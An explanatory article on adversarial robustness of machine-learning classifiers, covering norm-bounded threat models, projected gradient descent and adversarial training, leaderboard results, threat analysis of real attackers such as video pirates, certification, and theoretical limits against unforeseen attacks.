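# Adversarial Robustness Against Perceptible and Unforeseen Attacks

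## Adversarial examples and the usual assumptions about the attacker

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to give correct answers on inputs designed to make it fail. It matters when someone gains from the model's mistakes, as when a malware author wants a scanner to pass a file or an uploader wants a copyright filter to miss a film. Most research has studied an attacker who makes changes too small to see and follows a rule that the defender knows in advance. Other attackers make visible changes or use methods that the defender has never encountered.

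### Classifiers and how they fail

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. An image classifier takes a picture, which a computer stores as a grid of numbers, and returns a probability for each class ("stop sign 97%, yield sign 2%"). Its answer is the class with the highest probability. Engineers choose a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training procedure adjusts them on labelled examples to reduce the loss, a measure of error. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 2.3 when it is 10%. Accuracy is the share of new test inputs that the model classifies correctly.

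All this assumes that the test inputs come from the same source as the training inputs and that nobody is tampering with them, as *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) points out. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. This definition puts no limit on the size of the change. Many papers use a narrower definition. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), for example, describes adversarial examples as nearly indistinguishable from natural data. The broader definition is more useful here because the narrow one excludes visible attacks.

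Work on attackers who manipulate a classifier's inputs goes back at least to 2004. Research on small perturbations began in 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that a standard optimisation method could reliably find tiny changes to a picture that flipped a network's answer. A network good at recognising objects had seemed likely to ignore such changes, because they cannot turn one object into another. On some datasets, people could not tell the altered picture from the original, according to the summary in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The same altered picture also often fooled networks with different designs or different training data, so an attacker could develop an attack on one model and use it against another. Szegedy's group also noticed that training on such pictures could help, but producing them was then too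 slow to be practical.

### Saying what the attacker may do

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions. The goal may be any wrong answer or a specific one, such as "yield" for a stop sign. The two standard assumptions about knowledge are white-box access, where the attacker can read the model's weights and gradients, and black-box access, where the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs. The permitted actions are defined by a perturbation set, which contains all the altered versions of a given input that the attacker is allowed to submit. Attackers can also corrupt the training data, but that is a separate subject.

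Attacks must be restricted for a test of robustness to be meaningful, since an unrestricted attacker can change the correct answer. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot give the example of an attacker who replaces a stop sign with a real yield sign. A classifier that then answers "yield" is correct. The perturbation set should therefore contain only inputs whose true label has not changed, but this is hard to guarantee because the true label of a picture is decided by human judgment, not a formula. Small distance is a convenient substitute because a picture of a stop sign that has barely changed still shows a stop sign, so nobody has to check its label.

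Assuming that the attacker makes only small changes is convenient for experimenters, but it isn't based on findings about what attackers do. For malware, the same article requires only that the altered file still runs and does its malicious work, however large the change.

The distance between the original picture and the altered one is a norm of δ, the list of changes to every number in the picture. The L∞ norm is the largest single change, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. An Lp attack must keep one such norm within a budget, ε. Tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour pictures in ten classes, normally use ε = 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes, the usual budgets are 4/255 for L∞ and 3.0 for L2, the reference values in *Adversarial Frontiers*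 (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026). Computers store colour as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so 8/255 means eight steps.

The two norms allow quite different changes to a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 colour values. Under the L∞ budget, every value may change by up to eight steps at once. Under the L2 budget, one value may change by half its range if the others stay the same, or all of them may change by about two steps each.

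### A sticker and a shift

A 224×224 colour picture has 50,176 pixels and, at three colour values per pixel, 150,528 numbers, each from 0 to 1. With an L∞ limit of ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, the attacker may change every one of these numbers, but each by at most ε. A value of 0.500, for example, must stay between 0.469 and 0.531.

A sticker that covers 5% of the picture, about 2,509 pixels or a 50-by-50 square, and changes the values under it by 0.5 has an L∞ norm of 0.5, about sixteen times the budget of 0.031. Area doesn't affect this norm, so a sticker one pixel wide would exceed the budget by the same factor. Area does affect the L2 norm. The sticker changes about 7,526 values by 0.5 each, which gives √(7,526 × 0.25) ≈ 43.4, more than fourteen times the usual ImageNet budget of 3.0. Within that budget, an attacker could change 36 values by 0.5, or twelve whole pixels.

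Hardly anyone would notice if the picture, without the sticker, were moved one pixel to the right. But each position would then hold its left-hand neighbour's old value, so the change there would be the difference between the two. Where a dark pole (0.1) stands against a bright sky (0.9), the change is 0.8, more than 25 times the budget. The shifted picture would stay within the limit only if no two side-by-side pixels differed by more than 8/255, which roughly restricts it to nearly uniform images, such as a photograph of fog.

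So the L∞ distance is larger for the invisible shift than for the obvious sticker, which makes it a poor measure of what people notice, at least for changes of these kinds.

Mądry and colleagues note another problem with large budgets. An attacker who is allowed to change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same flat grey, which no classifier could label. They made the point about an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, a score that can only mean the test attack was too weak.

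### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

A white-box attacker finds a harmful δ by computing how the loss changes with each input value (the gradient) and moving the input to raise the loss. Training uses the same method on the network's weights, but to lower the loss. The crudest version of the attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes every input value by the full ε, up or down, in a single step. In Mądry and colleagues' tests on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.3 cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

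Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead. With the training settings of Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, it goes like this for ε = 8/255:

1. Start from a random δ inside the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every input value at x + δ, where x is the original picture.
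3. Move every value by 2/255 in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Pull any change that has gone beyond ±8/255 back to that limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2, for ten steps in all.

In symbols, with α for the step size, each round is

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, +ε )

For example, PGD might start with a random change of +3 to one colour value, in units of 1/255. If the gradient points upward, steps of 2 raise the change to 5, then 7, then 9, which the projection cuts back to 8. If changes elsewhere in the picture later reverse the gradient for this value, the next step lowers the change to 6. PGD is a stronger attack than FGSM because it recomputes the gradient after each step, while FGSM computes it only once.

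Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs generated afresh during training. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, y for the correct label, S for the allowed changes and E for the average over the data. The inner part represents the attacker, who looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer part represents the defender, who looks for weights that keep this worst loss low. For each batch of pictures, the training program runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions. A ten-step attack makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation, by Bartoldson and colleagues' count.

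If the loss is small for every δ in S, the formula guarantees that no allowed attack works. But PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so a small loss under PGD does not prove that a network meets this condition. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. The experiment supports this conjecture reasonably well but does not prove it. The choice of attack in training also matters. At large ε, networks trained on FGSM examples learned to handle the narrow range of images that FGSM produces but had no resistance to PGD, although both attacks draw on the same set S.

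The other limit comes from the formula itself, because the guarantee covers only what is in S and the training objective does not penalize errors on anything outside it.

### Two assumptions, not one

The usual choice of S assumes that the attacker's change is small and that the defender knows what form it will take. These assumptions are easy to conflate because a small L∞ ball satisfies both. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) separate them and urge researchers to study both perceptible attacks and attacks whose specifications are not known in advance.

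An attack can be perceptible, unforeseen or both. A perceptible attack makes a change that a person can see or hear but preserves the content or function the attacker needs. An unforeseen attack (called "unseen" in some papers) uses perturbations from a set that the defender did not know when building the defence.

| | The defender knew the form of the change | The defender did not |
|---|---|---|
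| **People do not notice the change** | An L∞ change within 8/255, against a model that trained on PGD attacks of that size | A one-pixel shift of the whole picture, against the same model |
| **People notice the change** | A rotated film frame, against a copyright filter that trained on rotated frames | A film frame under a distortion that the filter's builders never considered |

The min-max formula still works in the lower-left case because it doesn't require changes to be small. A defender can let S be "every rotation up to 30 degrees" and search over angles in the inner step. The upper-right case can arise even within the family of norms. Scionis and colleagues warn that a model robust to changes spread thinly over the whole picture may be substantially weaker against changes concentrated in a few values. For the lower-right case, Hendrycks and colleagues also give the example of malware,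 which doesn't need to resemble a harmless program as long as it gets past the detector.

An attack is unforeseen if it uses a set of allowed inputs that the defender did not anticipate. A better method of searching an anticipated set does not make an attack unforeseen, so PGD was a foreseen attack even though FGSM-trained networks failed against it. Unforeseen attacks also differ from adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs using knowledge of the particular defence, because "adaptive" refers to what the attacker knows rather than what the defender anticipated.

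The unrestricted attack, the least constrained kind, may use any input whose correct label is clear to people. The attacker need not start from an existing image or keep changes small. Defenders against these attacks sometimes let the model abstain from classifying inputs it flags as unreliable.

### How far researchers have solved the simple version

These two assumptions make progress easy to measure. The standard leaderboard, RobustBench, ranks models by robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly after a given attack. It uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four methods that includes modified versions of PGD. RobustBench uses a fixed attack because adaptive attacks are slow to design and impossible to standardise, but it also accepts results from adaptive attacks in case new defences overfit to AutoAttack.

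Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives the leading entry on each list:

| Dataset and budget | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes), L∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 45.8% under 20-step PGD, a somewhat easier test than AutoAttack. Scores have therefore risen about thirty points in nine years, and an attacker who keeps to the rules still gets a wrong answer on a quarter of these very small pictures. Progress has also slowed. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Outside the leaderboard, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reached 74.97% with a different kind of network in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Robustness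 also reduces ordinary accuracy. Bunzel finds that the ten most robust ImageNet models average 13 points below the best conventional one on unattacked pictures, though some of that gap comes from comparing different network designs.

More computing power alone will not close the gap with human performance. Bartoldson and colleagues trained increasingly large CIFAR-10 models, the best of which reached 74%, and fitted curves that level off near 90%. They estimate that matching human performance with current methods would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips.

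Human performance is also about 90%. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked pictures that had fooled their best model, and estimated that about a tenth of all attacked pictures no longer fit their original label. Changes are kept small so that the original label stays correct, but on pictures this size a budget of 8/255 does not always ensure this. A model with a perfect score on this test would therefore have to agree with some labels that people reject.

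Rankings also depend on the perturbation budget, ε. When Scionis and colleagues changed ε from the leaderboard's value, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places under L2, and all ten of their ImageNet models shifted by at least two under L∞. A defender who correctly predicts the attacker's norm but not ε can therefore still choose the wrong model.

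## Threat analysis of what real attackers can change

Leaderboard scores measure robustness only against attackers who stay within a norm budget. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found well over fifty recent papers on defences that assume the attacker receives a randomly drawn input and may change it by at most ε. Many of those papers cited security as their motive. They looked for a product or service whose attackers would be bound by these restrictions, and did not find one.

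Gilmer and colleagues use threat analysis: for each system, they work out what an attacker wants, what else that attacker could try and what each option would require. This can show that a rule fits a system badly, but not how often anyone attacks the system. They describe their own cases as sketches, made without knowing every relevant fact about the products.

### Five action spaces

An attacker's action space is the range of inputs the attacker can submit. It depends on whether the attacker can choose the starting input and on what the final input must preserve.

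| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no person can detect | No compelling case |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any change that leaves the content intact | A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Non-suspicious input | Any input that a person would take for a real one | A television advert carries a hidden command for a voice assistant |
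| Content-constrained input | Any input that carries the required payload | A spammer gets an advertisement past a filter, or a malware author gets a working program past a scanner |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief unlocks a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

A pirate streaming a live match has to show that particular match, but spammers and malware authors don't have to stay close to any original. A spammer can write any message that sells the product, and a malware author can write any program that does the damage.

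The people who see the altered input may help the attacker, oppose the attacker, or do neither. Viewers of a pirated boxing match are on the pirate's side and will put up with odd cropping or a camera pointed at a television screen, as long as they can follow the fight. When someone posts an intimate picture to humiliate the person in it, the audience neither helps nor opposes the attacker, and the picture only has to show clearly who the person is. A security guard beside a face-recognition camera opposes the attacker, so a banned visitor's disguise must pass for an ordinary face, though it can be anyone's.

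In the voice-assistant case, innocent-sounding audio matters only if somebody is in the room to hear it and the device does not confirm the order aloud. An attacker who doesn't mind the device answering probably doesn't mind the command sounding strange either, and so can alter the audio without constraint.

An attacker who can choose the starting input may not need to change it. The attacker can submit unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. The leading ImageNet model on RobustBench misclassifies 21.2% of unaltered photographs, so an attacker free to use any photograph needs about five tries on average (1/0.212). Adversarial training usually raises this error rate, which makes the model more vulnerable to the test set attack.

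Ian Goodfellow, one of the article's authors, disagreed on this point in the article. He argued that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and reuse them on other models. A defender should therefore estimate what share of inputs will come from attackers. If a defence lowers accuracy by *a* points on ordinary inputs and raises it by *b* points on attacked ones, it raises overall accuracy when attackers supply more than a/(a + b) of the inputs. For a loss of 5 points and a gain of 60, that threshold is 5/65, or about 8%. In one comparison that the article reproduces, it was 7.1%. The calculation is correct, but *b* depends on the attack, so a gain against small L∞ changes is little evidence of the gain against a pirate who crops the picture.

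### Whether attackers need to hide the change

Attackers often prefer changes that nobody notices, because these are easier to deny and may work for longer before the defender finds them. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change will make a visible one or start from a different input. A defence that blocks only invisible changes leaves these other options open.

The stop sign is the most familiar example in this literature. Suppose an attacker wants self-driving cars to crash at a particular junction. Computing a subtle pattern to put on the sign takes expertise, and the pattern has to work in every light and from every angle. It may also fail on the model inside the car. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time, because there is no sign left to recognise. The attacker could also cover the sign with a bag or a picture of another sign. Signs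 blow down in storms too, so the car's designers already need a safe way to handle a junction whose sign is missing.

This argument is hard to answer on effort. It is weaker on duration, since the next driver may report a fallen sign, while a subtle pattern could stay up for months. Even so, the attacker does not need a tiny perturbation. Gilmer and colleagues observe that the altered stop signs researchers had built were far from subtle. Real attackers may also have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

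Other popular examples are no more convincing. A driver who alters a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it can still be caught by the clerk who checks the photograph, whereas fake mud or a retractable cover would hide the plate from both. A fraudster who makes a cash machine read a larger sum on a cheque only gets the payment reversed sooner, because a bank teller who looks at the image will see that the amounts don't match.

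Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) replied in *AdVersarial* with a case where they consider the imperceptible-change model entirely appropriate. Some ad-blockers recognise advertisements by their appearance. An advertising network can download such a blocker and study its classifier at leisure. It has a particular advert to get through, and it doesn't want to disturb the reader. The case fits the standard rules well on access and on the fixed starting point, but less well on imperceptibility, because the reader never sees the original advert. The network could give the advert a visibly different border or background, provided it still sold the product. Still, the network has the means and the motive to use tiny pixel changes, and the stop-sign example has no such attacker.

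### Who moves first

Defence papers generally assume that the defender moves first and must withstand any attack that follows. The defender has a large advantage if the attacker moves first, because an attack method that doesn't depend on the defender's model produces inputs of one fixed kind, which the defender can collect and train on. This advantage is lost when the attacker adapts to the model, since the inputs are no longer of a fixed kind. Several research groups proposed detectors for adversarial examples without saying which of these situations they assumed, and other researchers then defeated the detectors with tailored attacks. Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules might have prevented this.

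Many real attackers and defenders face each other repeatedly. When spammers misspelled the words that filters looked for, researchers built a classifier that could cope with misspellings. It would still have failed in the worst case, but it handled what spammers were doing at the time. An attack stays unforeseen only until the defender has seen it and retrained, so the damage depends on what the attacker gains in the meantime. A spammer gains some days of delivery, while a thief who unlocks a stolen phone once has access to everything on it, which a later update can't undo.

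Hendrycks and colleagues turned this critique into two research directions, perceptible attacks and unforeseen attacks. Their malware example illustrates perceptible attacks, and their copyright example illustrates both, since an uploader may rotate a picture or apply a distortion that nobody had anticipated.

These directions need different methods. Adversarial training can cover rotations, but for distortions that nobody has listed, Gilmer and colleagues suggest simulating the problem by holding some families of transformations out of training and testing on those. They warn that this test is unlikely to be conclusive about an intelligent attacker, because random distortions usually do less damage than chosen ones. Hendrycks and colleagues add that defenders have resources that the standard problem leaves out. A car has several cameras, and an attacker would have to fool them consistently.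 A model could also adapt after deployment, and a service that limits queries may be practical to defend even if a white-box attack would defeat its model.

### The case for keeping the small problem

Researchers who defend work on Lp attacks mostly accept that real attackers can do more. In their 2018 conference tutorial, *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter listed rotations and other changes alongside small-norm changes and called the choice among them an important question. They set it aside because, they argued, researchers have to confront small changes anyway.

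Carlini and colleagues, who include both Mądry and Goodfellow, give the reason. Robustness to small Lp changes does not imply robustness to realistic attacks, but a model that fails on the small changes will almost certainly fail on the realistic ones too. If S is the set of small changes and T is a larger set that contains S, then

max over δ ∈ T of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≥ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

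because every move in S is also available in T. Robust accuracy under S is therefore a ceiling on robust accuracy under T. The leading CIFAR-10 model's 75.28%, for example, is the most it can score against attackers who may make those changes and others besides.

A network's accuracy against a restricted attack may be far higher than its accuracy against an attacker with more freedom. Gilmer and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which nobody had yet broken within its L∞ limit of 0.3. Their attack left every pixel within two steps of the pen stroke unchanged and altered the rest of the background freely. The digits stayed legible, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. A simpler attack, which needed no access to the weights, drew a line across the image at a random angle and found an error after a median of six tries. Training with a larger ε would not have solved the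 problem, because an L∞ ball large enough to include those backgrounds would also include images of other digits.

A higher ceiling doesn't make a model safer either. A model can improve from 60% to 75% under S and stay the same or get worse under T. A buyer can use the ceiling to rule out a defence, but not to decide which of two remaining defences is better against a pirate.

The premise that T contains S also fails for some attackers. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) draws on a security review at Microsoft of deployed systems with millions of users. It reports that most relevant attackers could not make small pixel-level changes at all. Someone who holds an object up to a camera can't raise one colour value by 3/255, so a model could fail every L∞ test and still withstand that person. The paper gives no count of attackers, so the evidence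 is one team's account, though the team had full access to the systems.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defends research on certifying ℓp robustness but fully states the objection that the norm-bounded attacker is both too weak, because real attackers can make larger changes, and too strong, because it needs complete control of the model's input. People who upload files come closest to having that control because they set every pixel, although a small change also has to survive any compression the site applies.

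#### Precision and proof

A norm also has the advantage of being exact. A second neural network could check whether two pictures mean the same thing, but Mangal and colleagues argue that an attacker might fool both networks at once, so any proof that relied on the second network would be worthless.

Limiting an attacker's changes with a norm makes it possible to prove that a model is robust to them. A model F is ε-locally robust at x if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x. A certifier is a program that tries to prove this for a given input. Verified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the certifier proves robust. If pictures of different classes are at least 2ε apart and changes within ε don't change the true label, an attacker who stays within ε can't push the model's expected accuracy below its verified robust accuracy, even with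 a search method that nobody has invented yet. The guarantee usually doesn't cover shifting a picture by one pixel, because that tends to move it farther than ε.

A certifier can also run after deployment, so that the system answers when the proof succeeds and abstains when it doesn't. The main obstacle is computation time. Complete certification, which always finds either a proof or a counterexample, is NP-complete for neural networks in general, so the time it needs can grow very quickly with the size of the network. Mangal and colleagues cite tools that, on a small network, needed up to five minutes per input to finish up to 80% of cases. They recommend training networks to be easy to certify instead. The same techniques extend to some visible changes, such as rotations, for which researchers bound the rotation parameters instead of the pixels.

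Most published robustness scores come from attacks, not proofs, and an attack that searches badly makes a defence look good. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later work found less robust than reported. One warning sign is what they call hardness inversion, where a defence scores higher against a strictly stronger attacker. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and an attacker who accepts any wrong answer has an easier task than one who needs a specific answer, such as "yield". If a paper reports 60% accuracy against white-box attacks but 50% against black-box ones, its white-box attack probably got stuck and the 60% is too high. Carlini and colleagues recommend similar checks, such as confirming that repeated small steps beat one large step and that accuracy falls to the level of guessing when the attacker's budget is very large, though a faulty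 test can still pass all of these checks.

Recent measurements are more consistent. Scionis and colleagues ranked defences at three test budgets, the largest three times the smallest, and their order stayed the same in six of eight combinations of norm and dataset. This stability holds only after someone has chosen ε, and no finding about attackers determines what it should be.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that research on language models shows how hard it is to work without precisely defined problems. A person who wants a chatbot to produce harmful text can type anything, so there is no original input to stay close to, and researchers can't easily agree on which outputs count as harmful. They conclude that a field that can't make progress on carefully scoped, formal problems has little hope of progress on vaguer ones. They consider robustness to Lp changes one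 of those formal problems and say it remains largely unsolved.

There is good reason to keep well-defined problems, but it doesn't favour the Lp problem in particular, because "every rotation up to 30 degrees" is just as well defined. According to Gilmer and colleagues, researchers originally hoped that a solution to this toy problem would carry over to others. Instead, the best solutions optimised the Lp score directly and seemed not to carry over. Mangal and colleagues cite studies in which Lp robustness brought some robustness to other changes, but experiments would have to show whether it does so reliably.

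#### Uses apart from security

Carlini and colleagues give two reasons for studying attacks even when there is no real attacker. One is to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a deliberate search may find it quickly. The other is to compare machines with people, since a model that beats people on ordinary pictures can do worse than random guessing on slightly altered ones. Mądry and Kolter add that adversarially trained networks respond to features that make more sense to people, but they need more training data and are sometimes less accurate.

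Gilmer and colleagues don't dispute this. They want researchers to present work on small perturbations as a contribution to machine learning, and to claim that it improves security only when it considers a realistic attacker. Rando and colleagues, on the other side of the argument, also ask researchers to state in each paper whether they are studying real vulnerabilities or seeking scientific understanding. The two sides still disagree about how much effort small perturbations deserve, and threat analysis alone can't settle that.

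### A threat model for a video filter

Carlini and colleagues want every defence to come with a stated threat model, because otherwise no experiment could refute its claims. The threat model also limits what counts as a refutation. If a defence is claimed to be robust only to L2 changes of up to 1.5, a successful L∞ attack does not refute the claim, though it may show that the claim has little value. The threat model should also answer Gilmer and colleagues' questions about starting points, observers and turns, and two questions from Evtimov and colleagues about the attacker's costs and the rest of the system.

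Take a hypothetical site that compares each uploaded video with a library of protected films and blocks any match.

| Question | Answer for the video filter |
|---|---|
| What does the attacker want? | To keep a copy of a particular film online. Any result other than a match will do. A different attacker may want the filter to block someone else's lawful video. |
| Where does the input start? | With that film. The pirate can choose the edition and cut it into clips, but can't substitute another film. |
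| What must survive? | Enough picture, sound and story for people to go on watching. |
| Who sees the result? | Viewers, who side with the pirate, and the film's owners, who may report the copy. |
| Which changes can the defender list? | Cropping, borders, rotation, mirroring, changes of speed and re-filming from a screen. |
| Which changes can't the defender list? | Any other distortion that viewers will tolerate. |
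| What does the attacker know? | Whether an upload stays up, and probably how such filters work in general. The weights are secret, but the site should also test the case in which they leak. |
| Who moves first, and does the contest repeat? | The site moves first and pirates respond. The site can then retrain on the copies it finds. |
| What does an attempt cost? | A few minutes of work, plus a new account if the site closes the old one. |
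| What else protects the system? | Upload limits, human reviewers and complaints from owners. |
| What do the defender's mistakes cost? | A missed copy costs the owner sales. A false match takes down a lawful video. |

Given these answers, a small L∞ budget is a poor main test because the pirate has no reason to stay within it. It can still serve as a quick first check, since a pirate who controls every pixel could also make small changes. The main test should use altered copies that viewers would still watch, with several kinds of distortion kept out of training. The site should publish the rate of false matches alongside the result, because a filter that blocks everything would also catch every pirated copy.

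The test should also count attempts. Suppose the filter catches 99% of altered copies and attempts are independent. A pirate who makes fifty attempts then has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, chance of at least one success. If the site closes the account after three blocked uploads, the chance per account is about 3%. Real pirates learn from each failure, so their attempts aren't independent and early cut-offs are more valuable. Evtimov and colleagues found that even attackers who knew every component of a system seldom succeeded on the first try, and they recommend that systems stop answering after several bad inputs. How much this helps the video site depends on how easily a pirate can open another account.

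A copy of a live boxing match that stays up for an hour may outlast the fight, so the site should measure how long copies stay up as well as whether it eventually removes them.

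## Theoretical guarantees when the attack is not specified in advance

The pirate in the video-filter example may use distortions that nobody has listed. A proof can cover such an attack only with a further assumption, because training examples alone do not determine the correct labels for inputs unlike any of them. Suppose that a learner (a training procedure) has never seen the input z, and that nothing connects z's label to the examples. The label could be 0 or 1, and whatever the trained model answers is wrong in one of those cases. In that case, an attacker who is allowed to submit z can cause an error without doing anything else.

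Theorists usually begin by assuming that the correct labels follow a rule in a known class of classifiers, such as all the straight lines that divide a plane. They measure the richness of a class by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that it can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is finite and the test inputs come from the same source as the training inputs, a learner with enough examples will seldom make a mistake.

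Against an unknown attacker this is not enough. Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, use an example on the number line. There are only two genuine inputs, −3 with label 1 and 3 with label 0. Each classifier is a threshold that answers 1 up to some point and 0 beyond it, a class whose VC dimension is just one. Now consider two possible attackers:

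- One can move the input −3 by up to five units but can't touch 3. Any threshold between 2 and 3 withstands this attacker.
- The other can move 3 by up to five units but can't touch −3. Any threshold between −3 and −2 withstands this one.

Suppose one attacker can change an input with label 1 into the input 0, and another can do the same to an input with label 0. The training data are the same whichever attacker the model will face, so a model built from the data alone must fail against one of them. A guarantee therefore needs a limit on the attacker or an extra resource for the learner, such as the ability to query the attack program or to abstain from predicting.

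### Two attacks that no classifier withstands

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) describes a simple task in which a classifier can withstand either of two attacks but not both, even when both are known in advance.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong clue, x₀, which equals y with probability p₀. It also has d weak clues, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d. If p₀ = 0.95, d = 400 and α = 2, then η = 0.1. One weak clue is barely better than guessing, but the sum of all 400 has mean 40y and standard deviation 20, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

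One attacker has an L∞ budget of 2η, so it can change each clue by up to 0.2. Shifting every weak clue by 0.2 against the label moves each one's mean from 0.1 to −0.1, but a shift that small can't reverse the strong clue. The other attacker has an L1 budget of 2, so the sizes of all its changes can add up to at most 2. It can turn the strong clue from 1 to −1, but it can move the sum of the weak clues by at most 2.

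| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Under the L∞ attack | Under the L1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the strong clue | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Adds up the weak clues | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.1% |

A cleverer combination of the clues doesn't solve the problem. Take an input whose strong clue looks like +1 and whose weak clues look like −1. It could be a +1 input after the L∞ attack or a −1 input after the L1 attack. Both routes lead to exactly the same distribution of inputs, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same holds with the signs reversed. For every classifier, then,

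accuracy under the L∞ attack + accuracy under the L1 attack ≤ 1

The average is at most 50%, which a program that always answers +1 also achieves.

Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for L∞ noise and small image shifts. They arrange the clues in a grid, so that a shift of up to three pixels can hide the strong clue in any of 49 positions. One classifier keeps its error below 10% against the noise and another does so against the shifts, but any single classifier averages at least about 42.5% error across the two.

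An attacker can also mix the two kinds of change. Tramèr and Boneh construct a classifier that errs at most 35% of the time when the attacker has an L∞ budget of 3/√d and an L1 budget of 3 but must choose one kind of change for each input. If the attacker can instead use two thirds of the L∞ budget and one third of the L1 budget on the same input, no classifier does better than guessing. The mixture moves the strong clue to zero and centres the weak clues on zero, so the input contains no information about its label. A defence can therefore pass a separate test for each attack and still fail against a combination.

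These proofs assume that every clue is vulnerable to one of the attacks and that each attack's budget is large enough to reverse its clues. A deployed system may have other evidence, such as the soundtrack when a pirate alters only the picture. People recognise photographs under slight noise and under slight shifts, so ordinary photographs must contain clues that survive both. Tramèr and Boneh accept that their distributions are much simpler than real data. They suspect that current networks rely on superficial statistics that behave like these clues, and their networks lost some robustness to each attack when trained on several. The theorem shows why adding an attack to the training list can weaken a model against those already on it, but it doesn't show that a video filter must face this trade-off.

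### Learning from an attacker

In the number-line example, the learner could find out which attacker it faces with one question. It could propose a threshold at 2.5 and ask for an altered version of the input 3 that this threshold misclassifies. The second attacker could supply one, such as 0, but the first could not.

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) gives a general method for a learner that doesn't know the perturbation set but has access to a perfect attack oracle. The oracle takes any classifier and any labelled example, and either returns an altered version that the classifier gets wrong or correctly reports that none exists. The learner submits its current classifier with each training example in turn. Whenever the oracle returns an altered example, the learner adds it to its data with the correct label and updates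 the classifier. It stops after a full pass in which no attack succeeds.

The number of updates depends on the Littlestone dimension ℓ of the class. This is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent who chooses inputs one at a time can force on the best possible learner, given that some classifier in the class labels every input correctly. For a class of n thresholds, ℓ is about log₂ n because the learner can search by halving, so for a million thresholds the dimension is about twenty. The method needs on the order of (ℓ + log(1/δ))/ε training examples, and at most ℓ times as many queries, to keep the error under attack below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

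No method can avoid this dependence altogether. Montasser and colleagues prove this by choosing at random from n perturbation sets that each require a different threshold. Even a learner given the exact distribution of genuine inputs needs at least about ½ log₂ n queries to learn enough about the chosen set, or about ten queries for a million thresholds. A continuous line has infinitely many thresholds, so no finite number of queries is enough for every perturbation set.

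The guarantee depends on the oracle assumption, which a deployed system can rarely meet. Someone has to program the perturbation set into the oracle, so the set must still be specified even though the learner doesn't know it. Even for simple sets, deciding that no attack exists is usually too hard to compute, and PGD can't do it. Montasser and colleagues show that a learner with an imperfect attack program can still obtain a guarantee, but only against that program and only if it doesn't change over time.

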